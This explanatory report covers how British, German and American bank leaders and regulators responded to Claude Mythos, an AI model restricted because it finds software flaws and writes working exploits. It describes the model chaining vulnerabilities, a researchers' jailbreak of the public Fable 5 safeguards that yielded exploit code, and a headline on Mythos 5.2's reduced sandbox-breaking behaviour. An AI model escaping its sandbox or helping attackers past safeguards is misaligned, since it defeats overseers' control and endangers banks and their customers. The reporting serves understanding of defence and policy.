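# How bank executives responded to Claude Mythos

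## What Claude Mythos is and who was allowed to use it

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose large language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic restricted access because the model can find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. Banks depend on software, much of it old, and within two weeks the heads of several of the largest had taken public positions on Mythos. The chief executive of Barclays warned that stronger models would follow, while the chief executive of Deutsche Bank saw no cause for panic. Some of the executives who spoke ran banks that were already using the model and others ran banks that could not get it, which affects how their remarks can be interpreted.

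### What Anthropic announced

According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. OpenBSD has a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

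*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post of the same day, described how the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked Mythos, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then took a file each, starting with the most likely. Each copy read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to test the guess, and either reported a bug or concluded there was none. Another copy judged whether each reported bug was real and whether it mattered, and human specialists checked the most serious ones before Anthropic told the people who maintain the software.

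Mythos improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, which earlier models could already do. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos did it 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's outer defences, so these were not complete attacks on a real user's machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack in the morning. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, without training specifically for this purpose.

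Mythos produced no successful attack from a remote machine in several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. It did build attacks that let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Carlini and colleagues had to leave more than 99% of the flaws undescribed because they had not yet been fixed. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their reports so that they could later prove they had held those documents all along. They also had contractors review 198 reports by hand, and the contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. That is decent evidence about those 198 reports, but outsiders still had to rely largely on Anthropic's word for the claim of "thousands".

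The UK government's AI Security Institute published independent results within a week. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, summarises them. The institute's tasks require models to find and attack a planted flaw. Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any model before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, passed 71.4%. Both models fully took over a simulated company network in some of their attempts. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos, but within weeks OpenAI also had a model of this kind.

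### The terms, in one bank's payment system

Suppose a bank runs a program that reads payment instructions from its business customers. The programmer reserved memory for a payment reference of 96 characters but forgot to make the program check the length, so a longer reference spills into the neighbouring memory. This oversight is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. It does no harm by itself. An *exploit* is the code or method that uses the vulnerability. Here, it would be a payment instruction with a reference written so that the extra characters make the server carry out the attacker's commands.

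If the people who maintain the program do not know about the vulnerability, it is a *zero-day*, and no repair exists. Once they learn of it, they can write a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch might be a single line that rejects long references. The bank still has to test the patch carefully before installing it, because a faulty patch could block valid payments.

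The example is invented but realistic. One of the flaws Mythos found had been in FreeBSD, another operating system, for 17 years. A file-sharing service accepted up to 400 bytes of data into a space with room for 96. Mythos found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it with no human help after the initial request. Anyone on the internet could have used the exploit to take full control of an affected server.

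Once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack banks that have not yet installed the patch. According to Carlini and colleagues, turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw. They gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as likely to be exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day. Installing patches once a month was a tolerable risk for a bank when attackers needed weeks, but it is now more dangerous.

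Attackers can also combine several minor vulnerabilities into one serious attack, which security specialists call *chaining*. One flaw in the payment program might reveal where it keeps its data in memory, and another might let an outsider write to memory without knowing what is stored where. Each flaw is of little use alone, but together they let the attacker find and change the record that sets who has administrator rights. Mythos repeatedly chained flaws in the Linux kernel, up to four at a time.

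If the payment program runs on a *legacy system*, such as a 1990s computer that its maker no longer supports, the maker will not issue a patch. The bank can try to write its own patch or replace the system, which may take years. In the meantime, it can use a *compensating control*, a protective measure such as cutting the machine off from every connection it does not need.

### Why banks felt exposed

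None of the flaws that Anthropic described in April was in a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser exploit that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank, in Carlini and colleagues' example. But banks use the same operating systems, browsers and open-source components as everyone else, and they use many of them. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quoted the consultancy Deloitte, which described bank technology as a "patchwork" of open-source parts, outside suppliers' platforms, cloud services and highly regulated transaction systems. A bank cannot repair most of that itself and has to wait for its suppliers. The danger from flaws in their software and in other systems the bank depends on is called *third-party risk*.

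The age of some of the code in banks' core systems made matters worse. Before April, a bank could take some comfort from decades-old code having run all that time without a disaster. The discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in one of the most carefully reviewed operating systems makes that comfort hard to keep. Repairs are also hard to schedule. Customers expect card payments and transfers to work at all hours, so a bank cannot switch off these services for long to install and test a patch. Carlini and colleagues urged software makers to supply fixes that need no restart, which would help, though mostly with modern systems.

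Aldasoro and colleagues also pointed out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that makes the way in easier to find can therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt it at the same speed. They added that banks and payment systems are among the most heavily targeted and most closely linked parts of the economy, so trouble at one can spread. Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic about the long run, expecting defenders to gain more from such models because developers could remove flaws before releasing their software. They made no such prediction for the transition, and conceded that attackers might have the advantage at first if AI companies released such models carelessly. Both views implied that it mattered a great deal who got the model early.

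### Who got access in the spring

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive security work. It had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Ten were technology companies or bodies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The eleventh was JPMorgan Chase, the only bank Anthropic named. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

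On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in Washington about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend.

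By 13 April four banks besides JPMorgan were testing Mythos internally, according to unnamed sources in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and government officials were encouraging banks to run it against their own systems. The four were Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley. In a letter of 8 June published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that all five banks had indicated they had access. Wells Fargo's chief executive also received the letter, but Waters did not name Wells Fargo among the banks with access.

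Banks elsewhere had a longer wait. British banks still had no access at the end of May, and eurozone banks were waiting as well.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 it had started with. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group leaned towards power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of its members were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. Broadridge, which sells technology to much of the financial industry, joined in June. A bank without access still benefits if a supplier like Broadridge fixes flaws in its code.

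A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new version under two names, both using the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards that pass requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners, as an upgrade that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview. As a condition of use, Anthropic would keep all traffic with Mythos 5 for 30 days to detect misuse, which a bank might well consider before submitting its own source code.

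### The June shutdown

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans.

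The order covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, the model that the American banks had been testing since April, although headlines made it sound as if all access to Mythos had ended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that all the company's other models were unaffected. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to the preview still had it. In principle, a bank that had not moved to Mythos 5 during the three days it was available could keep using the preview.

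Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company explained more on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued its order after learning of the Amazon report.

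Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. These are Anthropic's own findings, and it had a stake in the outcome. It did take the bypass seriously enough to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Oddly, the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, although the complaint concerned the safeguards on the public model. The two share an underlying model, but Anthropic did not say whether that was the reason.

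Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" to use Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic statement carried by DW. These could include banks, though Anthropic named none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, subject to conditions that Kutler and Weldon describe as negotiated. Anthropic said that day that it was still working with the government on access for its wider group of American and foreign Glasswing partners. On 1 July it announced that access to both models was restored.

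### Later versions and access by application

Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that it too was limited to vetted partners. Anthropic made a larger change for banks on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, under which security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its models. Glasswing's members moved into one of these levels. A bank's security team could now apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose the bank as a partner.

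Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as before with access by application and alongside a public counterpart, Fable 5.2, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). One test used 1,829 flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them again, while Opus 5.5, a model in Anthropic's next tier down, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that any customer with an enterprise subscription, even one outside the verification programme, can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans the customer's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed.

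## Barclays: stronger models will follow, while British banks wait for access

C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive of Barclays, had to judge Mythos without being able to use it. In April, Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were asking Anthropic for access, O'Donoghue reported in *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. On Friday 17 April, ten days after Anthropic's announcement, Venkatakrishnan spoke in Washington at a meeting of the Group of Thirty (G30), a private body of senior bankers, central bankers and economists. It took place alongside the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings, where regulators were already publicly voicing concern about the model.

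Venkatakrishnan called Mythos "a serious issue" and told the meeting to expect "a Mythos 2 and a Mythos 3", arriving with "probably distressing frequency". *Mythos a serious threat but more will follow, Barclays CEO says*, a Reuters report in The Star, paraphrased him as saying that Mythos was a serious threat to the global banking system, and this stronger wording was repeated around the world. His quoted words are milder about Mythos itself and show more concern about later models.

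### The argument

Venkatakrishnan made the case in a few sentences, so some of the reasoning here is inferred. Each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed, in code the bank thought it had cleaned. A bank therefore can't do one large round of patching and return to its normal routine. It has to search again after every release and assume that attackers will eventually be searching too. He described this as an arms race that forces lenders to innovate.

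He expected the race to be hardest on older and larger institutions that may be running legacy systems. A bank can repeatedly test a 30-year-old payment program with new models, but the findings are only useful if someone can still change the program. Much of this software survives because it handles large volumes of transactions that a bank cannot easily interrupt, according to Business Quarter's *Barclays pushes Claude deeper into banking operations* (2026).

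British authorities soon took a similar view. In a joint statement on 15 May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that the risks would probably grow as more advanced models became available. They told firms to take account of their exposure from systems that were at the end of their life or no longer supported by their makers. But they expected the most trouble at firms that had underinvested in basic security. Those firms are not necessarily old or large. A large bank has more old systems than a small one, but it also has far more money and staff to deal with them.

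Barclays itself has both kinds of system. Venkatakrishnan told investors in July that its American consumer bank had 25 million customers and no branches, and described it as the part of the group that had gone furthest in digitising and harmonising its systems. Barclays's British corporate clients were still moving from five platforms to one. The burden depends on the state of each system, although "older and larger" is a fair first guess at who will struggle.

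### Testing the forecast

The prediction about frequency is easy to check. The table lists the Mythos models Anthropic released up to November and the first OpenAI model that independent testers found to be about as capable as the original Mythos.

| Date (2026) | Model | Days since the release above |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | 30 |
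| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 33 |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 69 |

*OpenAI Expands GPT-5.5-Cyber Access to UK Banks Amid Anthropic's Restrictions* (Miller, 2026) is the source for the OpenAI date, which is 20 days after the G30 meeting. Anthropic released its own successors two to three months apart. If the April preview was the first Mythos, the "Mythos 3" mentioned in the speech arrived on 1 September and a fourth followed ten weeks later. Four comparable or stronger models in seven months is a fast pace for any bank, because replacing a core system can take years.

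Venkatakrishnan's forecast was a fairly safe one, since AI companies release new versions several times a year and OpenAI had released another security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, the same week as his speech. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026) described GPT-5.4-Cyber as a tool to help security professionals work faster, whereas Mythos could go from a prompt to a finished exploit unaided. Venkatakrishnan's contribution was to tell financiers that stronger models would follow when most of the discussion was about Mythos alone.

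The evidence that each model was more powerful than the last is weaker. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger. The published test of Mythos 5.2 compared it with a cheaper Anthropic model, so it does not show how much the Mythos models had improved since April.

Release dates are also a poor guide to the danger to banks, which depends on when attackers get such models, and Anthropic restricted access to every version of Mythos. Still, Anthropic's own tests after the June shutdown showed that some of the ability was already available in rival models. The tests covered only a few flaws, and finding a flaw falls far short of breaking into a bank. But they support the general point that a bank cannot base its plans on one company's access policy.

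### Was the sector "prepared"?

On 22 April, five days after Venkatakrishnan spoke, a British industry group met to discuss the new models. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) brings together the financial authorities, a range of firms and the government's National Cyber Security Centre. Its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, took a very different tone from his. They announced after the meeting that the industry was "prepared for these developments" and for emerging cyber risks more broadly, James (2026) reported for Reuters.

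Taken literally, this does not contradict Venkatakrishnan, because a bank can be prepared for a problem that he expected to keep coming back. The co-chairs added that firms would need to keep working on effective practices, and mentioned using AI for defence and looking for ways to automate the response to attacks. The group planned to meet again in early May with more of the industry present.

The co-chairs offered little support for the word "prepared". They gave no measure of preparedness, and the big British lenders had not been able to run Mythos against their own systems, so they could not know what it would find. Some banks in the United States had started testing, and Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* quotes the research firm Evident as writing that the early findings showed "just how badly they needed it". Bank of England officials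 also differed in their public statements. The governor, Andrew Bailey, had said the week before that regulators needed to assess the threat quickly. That same month he suggested that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

CMORG's own guidance, published on 4 June, makes the April wording look even more generous. *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that firms might have to cut the time they take to repair flaws from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours, while weighing the speed of each patch against the risk of interrupting a service. The group called this an immediate challenge and told firms to adapt now. The industry was prepared in April only in the loose sense that it had committees, contacts and procedures in place, since it needs to repair its systems several times faster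 than it does today. Venkatakrishnan's description was more useful to a bank deciding what to spend.

By the end of May, some security experts were telling Reuters that fears of unlimited hacking with Mythos were exaggerated. A central bank also has to avoid frightening depositors when it speaks publicly, which may explain its choice of word better than any technical assessment does.

### Six weeks after "next week"

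In April, British banks had some reason to expect access to Mythos soon. On 16 April, the day before the G30 meeting, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, told Bloomberg Television that the company would bring Mythos to British financial institutions "in the next week". Bloomberg Law reported the plan in *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). White said she had heard from many British chief executives in the preceding days. She said Anthropic had wanted to start with a small group, learn from what it found and then widen access deliberately.

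Six weeks later, on 29 May, Bailey confirmed in another Bloomberg interview, at a central banking conference in Reykjavik, that British banks still had no access to Mythos. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the matter had got "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). He could not explain why the process differed from one company to another.

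Bailey spoke two weeks before the US order behind the June shutdown, so that order cannot explain the delay in April and May. The cause of the delay was less formal, and Bailey evidently did not know the details, although he had talked to both sides. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models, but Bailey did not link the delay to it.

He also argued that Washington should care because banks are so closely connected that a country cannot keep its own banks safe by protecting them alone. An American bank that has patched everything still sends payments to British banks that have not. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements worried about the same connections, which he gave as a reason to share the tool.

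### OpenAI's offer

Within days, at the start of June, OpenAI offered its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine leading British banks, the BBC reported. Retail Banker International, citing the BBC, said that Lloyds Banking Group, HSBC and Nationwide were due to receive it and that NatWest and Santander were already using it under existing arrangements. Barclays was not among the five banks named, though it may have been one of the unnamed ones.

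George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now holds a senior post at OpenAI, presented the offer as a matter of principle. He told the BBC that OpenAI did not want to keep the tool to itself, though it would limit access to approved organisations. The clear contrast with Anthropic suited OpenAI's commercial interests. Both companies charge for their models, although Anthropic had set aside $100 million to cover use of the preview.

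Anthropic answered that Mythos was the more capable model and so needed more caution, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. Independent evidence gives little support to the claim that Mythos was more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found "a similar level of performance" in the two models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on its expert-level tasks. Those tasks use deliberately planted flaws, so they may miss some of what Mythos can do in real software. But a bank's security chief choosing a tool in June had no strong reason to think that OpenAI's was worse.

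This makes the wait less serious. If comparable models keep appearing, as Venkatakrishnan predicted, a bank that misses one has to wait a month or two for another. The banks OpenAI named were offered something similar about eight weeks after Mythos was announced. That delay is long enough to matter when an exploit can take less than a day to write, but it is much shorter than the headlines about British banks being shut out implied. Banks with no such tool were in a worse position, and the reports do not show how many there were.

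### The case for British AI

Six weeks later the big lenders were still asking for Mythos. In the second week of July the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks, whom Reuters did not name, said they had no timeline for getting it. Seers reported this on 14 July in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, along with an interview with Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank. Rees, whom the finance ministry had appointed in January as an "AI champion" for the sector, said only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the British operations of American lenders. How much a bank in Britain knew about its own weaknesses could therefore depend on where its parent company was based.

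"We don't have two years here," Rees told Reuters. She concluded that Britain should build its own AI infrastructure and models and train people to run them, so that it would not depend entirely on American technology. She also said it should build ties with AI companies outside the United States, for example in France and China.

The June shutdown is the best evidence for her argument. A foreign government's order cut customers off from two models overnight, though they had done nothing wrong, and a bank that had built its defences around one of them would have had to improvise. A British model would not carry that risk. But Rees's own deadline is a reason to doubt this remedy, because a country without a leading AI developer is unlikely to produce a model of this class in under two years. At the present rate, the American companies may have released eight or ten more by then. Buying from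 several countries is quicker, as BNP Paribas showed by working with the French company Mistral. Chinese suppliers would be harder to use for this purpose, since a bank would be putting its source code, or at least details of its weak points, under another foreign government's jurisdiction.

Her fellow appointee Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds, made the more modest suggestion that the government could designate AI companies as "critical" suppliers to the finance sector, a status it had just announced for four American cloud providers. Financial regulators would then have some oversight of the AI companies' reliability. That would help with banks' existing dependence on these companies, but it would not give banks access to a model that the US government refuses to let out of the country.

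Rees and Dhawan's proposals appeared the same day in a government plan for AI in financial services. In a speech that evening, Bailey again asked Washington for a more cooperative approach. He responded to the delay by seeking international coordination over the American models, while Rees wanted Britain to need them less. Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun releasing Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, but did not name any British bank. Seven weeks later, Mythos 5.1 replaced Mythos 5 as the top model in Anthropic's line.

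### What Barclays did next

Venkatakrishnan did not repeat his warning in his prepared remarks to investors. His opening statement on the bank's first-quarter results, eleven days after the G30 meeting, covered a £228 million loss from a fraud at a borrower, rising energy prices and lending to riskier companies, but did not mention Mythos or cyber risk, according to MarketBeat's *Barclays Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Neither he nor the finance director, Anna Cross, raised either subject in their opening remarks on 28 July, according to Stock Alarm's transcript (2026). The topics in AlphaSense's *Barclays PLC Earnings*, a summary of the third-quarter call, are also financial, such as competition for deposits.

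Silence on a results call is weak evidence of indifference, because analysts mostly ask about income and costs, and a bank has good reason not to discuss its defences in public. But it left investors with no figure from Barclays for what the arms race would cost.

The calls do show Barclays working on its legacy systems, though the stated purpose was efficiency. In April Venkatakrishnan announced that all corporate banking clients could now use iPortal, the single system that replaces the five older platforms, and Barclays expected to finish moving them during 2026. In July Cross said the bank expected to spend up to £500 million in the second half of the year on restructuring to cut costs, and she listed "platform modernization" among the aims of its investment programme. The spending should also make the bank easier to defend, because Barclays no longer has to patch an old platform once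 it has been switched off.

By October Barclays was using Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models to help modernise legacy systems, and it expected half of its developers to be using the programming tool Claude Code by the end of the year. According to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), the bank also runs about 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. Venkatakrishnan's warning about Anthropic's models did not stop his bank from buying them. Business Quarter points out that AI-written code can contain mistakes of its own, so a bank that modernises quickly without careful review and testing may replace old vulnerabilities with new ones.

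None of this shows that Barclays has Mythos. The reports on its use of Claude in October and November describe ordinary versions of the model. Since the autumn, the bank has been able to apply for access directly or have Mythos 5.2 scan its code through Claude Security, but it is unclear whether it has done either.

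## Deutsche Bank: no panic, and close contact with supervisors

On Monday 20 April, Christian Sewing told journalists that German banks saw no reason to panic. Three days earlier, the Barclays chief had warned the Group of Thirty that stronger models would follow. Like him, Sewing was judging a model that his bank apparently could not use. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access, according to the Reuters report *Deutsche Bank CEO says 'everyone' trying to access Anthropic's Mythos*, published by CNA.

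Sewing has run Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, since 2018. When he spoke about Mythos, he was also president of the Association of German Banks (BdB), which lobbies for the country's private banks. Bloomberg's *German banks aren’t panicking over Mythos AI threat, Sewing says* makes clear that he was speaking for the association. Reuters identified him only as the head of Deutsche Bank, so many readers will have thought he was describing that bank's own defences. He was describing the association's member banks, some of which are small. They don't include the savings banks and cooperative banks, which make up much of German banking and have their own lobbies.

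### What he claimed

Sewing's best-known remark was that Mythos caused no "panic" and set off no "alarm bells". Bloomberg and Reuters give slightly different English versions, presumably because he was speaking German, and the Reuters version includes "right now". The remark describes a mood, so later events can hardly prove it wrong. He went further when he added that "the banks are prepared for this and have their own responses".

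His reasons were that European banks had done "a tremendous amount of work" on their cyber defences in recent years and were in close contact with regulators. The work was surely real, but the banks did it to keep out attackers who needed days or weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit. Talking to regulators shows that the banks were paying attention, but it doesn't fix their software. As far as anyone knew, no German bank had run Mythos on its own systems, so Sewing could not know what it would find there. The British industry group that called itself "prepared" two days later had the same problem.

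As president of a banking lobby, Sewing also has reasons to stress calm. Customers who doubt a bank's security may move their money, and doubts about the whole sector can hurt a small bank even if its own systems are sound. Alarm can also lead to new rules, which the lobby's members would have to pay to follow. His statement may still be true, but he would probably have said much the same if his members had been moderately worried.

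Sewing said that Mythos belonged in the banks' "day-to-day risk management" and called it "something we have to live with". His view was closer to the Barclays warning than the headlines implied, since both men expected a lasting problem. It is unclear whether the banks' existing routine of planned patching will be enough. In May a spokesperson for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global (2026) that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches were "in question" and could become "structurally inadequate". If they do, the banks will have to rebuild that routine, which is a much bigger job than day-to-day risk management.

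Sewing's remark that "everyone is trying to gain access" was roughly accurate, since banks in several countries were asking Anthropic for the model. Deutsche Bank was presumably among them, though Sewing is not quoted as saying that it had asked. A Deutsche Bank spokesperson later declined to discuss "individual suppliers or specific AI models" with S&P Global.

Sewing defended the restriction on access even though it kept his own members out. He thought it "entirely appropriate" for the time being, because it avoided "a situation of over-generalisation" that could make the problem worse. He seems to have meant that a wide release would put the tool into too many hands before anyone had fixed the flaws it could find. But some other banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, according to a source in CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as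 global regulators review risks*.

The next day Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called for "all relevant institutions" to have access to Mythos to avoid distorting competition, Koranyi reported in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Nagel also wanted to prevent misuse. He and Sewing could therefore both have accepted a restricted release that included European banks, but only Nagel was pressing for one.

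### The association's working group and the supervisors' questions

The association had started work on Mythos before its president spoke. On 16 April Kolja Gabriel, its executive board member for technology, said it was consulting its member banks' cyber experts. Sims reports in *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* that the association was also talking to the finance ministry, the Bundesbank and BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor.

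Gabriel also gave a better argument for limited access than Sewing did. He said that IT security firms were using Mythos "in a controlled manner" to close vulnerabilities, and that the association expected a series of software updates shortly. By this argument, German banks could leave much of the search for vulnerabilities to their suppliers. But no supplier will look for flaws in programs that a bank wrote for itself, or for mistakes in how it connected its systems.

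It also leaves the bank with a lot of patching to do in a short time. The same day, BaFin told financial firms to be ready for the discovery of vulnerabilities that they would have to deal with "promptly and quickly". Large banks have departments for this work. On 20 April, Sewing announced the association's working group for smaller banks, which would provide information and guidance and discuss possible defence scenarios.

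That was a sensible thing for a lobby to do. A small bank may have only a few security staff, who cannot easily follow every new model while also testing patches, and the members largely face the same flaws in the same products. A working group can tell them which updates are urgent and what to do if a supplier is late, though the banks must still install the updates themselves. Neither Sewing nor Gabriel said how many banks were taking part or what the group would produce. Three weeks later the association said only that it was in "continuous dialogue" with its members and the authorities, and that banks already had a high level of cyber preparedness.

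The "close contact" with supervisors was also real, though limited at first. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the eurozone, including Deutsche Bank, while BaFin and the Bundesbank oversee most of the smaller German ones. Reuters reported on 16 April that ECB supervisors were about to question bankers about Mythos. A banking source said that by 20 April the ECB and other regulators had asked banks whether they were aware of the threat and able to respond to it.

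A bank could answer these questions without testing anything. Any bank that read the news knew about the threat by then, and it had to judge its ability to respond from experience with weaker tools. Sewing's calm on the day he spoke matched the mood of supervisors in Europe, who told Reuters that they were "not yet overly concerned" and were assessing the model through their existing procedures for cyber resilience.

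The calm did not last. On 13 May Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, urged banks to prepare quickly for attacks made with Mythos or similar tools. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* described this as a step from private guidance towards a supervisory expectation, and a formal demand for plans followed in the summer. By October regulators in Europe and the United States were asking banks about AI agents and models built in China, and about how they would recover from a cyberattack, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). Sewing could still say that banks and supervisors were in close contact, but this was now less reassuring.

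### The eurozone's wait for access

The wait looked likely to be short when Sewing accepted limited access "for now". On 21 April three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic planned to provide Mythos to European banks soon. One thought it could happen within days and another said days or weeks (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*). Anthropic first had to check that it could extend access securely.

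In an interview in late April, Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, told Becker, a Reuters reporter, that the European Commission and European governments should officially request the technology from Anthropic "or rather the United States". He had already recognized that the decision might lie with the US government. The interview took place about a month before the governor of the Bank of England linked the British banks' delay to the US administration, and well before the June order that barred foreigners from using Mythos 5.

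Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, according to S&P Global's source, and Elderson confirmed this publicly five days later. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he said, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026), and he argued that it made acting now even more critical. An attacker with a comparable tool will not wait until the bank has one. Banks can also do much without a special model, such as installing patches faster and switching off systems they no longer need.

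ENISA, which advises governments and companies and coordinates between them, was the first European Union body offered access to Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that it would admit the agency to Project Glasswing. A week after the US order of 12 June, The Next Web reported that ENISA would not get access. Two American companies, the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they still had the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep using the preview, so it is hard to tell whether the order required the company to turn ENISA away.

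Washington lifted its controls at the end of June, but on 8 July TechCentral.ie (2026) still described eurozone banks as lacking access to the restricted models. Talks over ENISA's access continued through the summer, partly because the two sides could not agree on its type and scope. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, but ENISA could not use it. The British government's AI Security Institute could not use it either, though it had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model.

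ENISA's access to the model helps banks only indirectly, through any repairs to shared software that follow from its tests. It did not let banks in Frankfurt or Paris use the model to scan their own payment systems.

It is unclear whether Deutsche Bank or any other German bank has used the routes to Mythos that Anthropic opened in October and November. So for eurozone banks, the "for now" of 20 April lasted at least until July and perhaps until October. Sewing's patience would have done little harm if access had come within weeks, as Reuters's sources expected. Because the wait lasted months, Nagel's demand seems to have reflected the banks' interests better, although other companies had produced comparable models by then.

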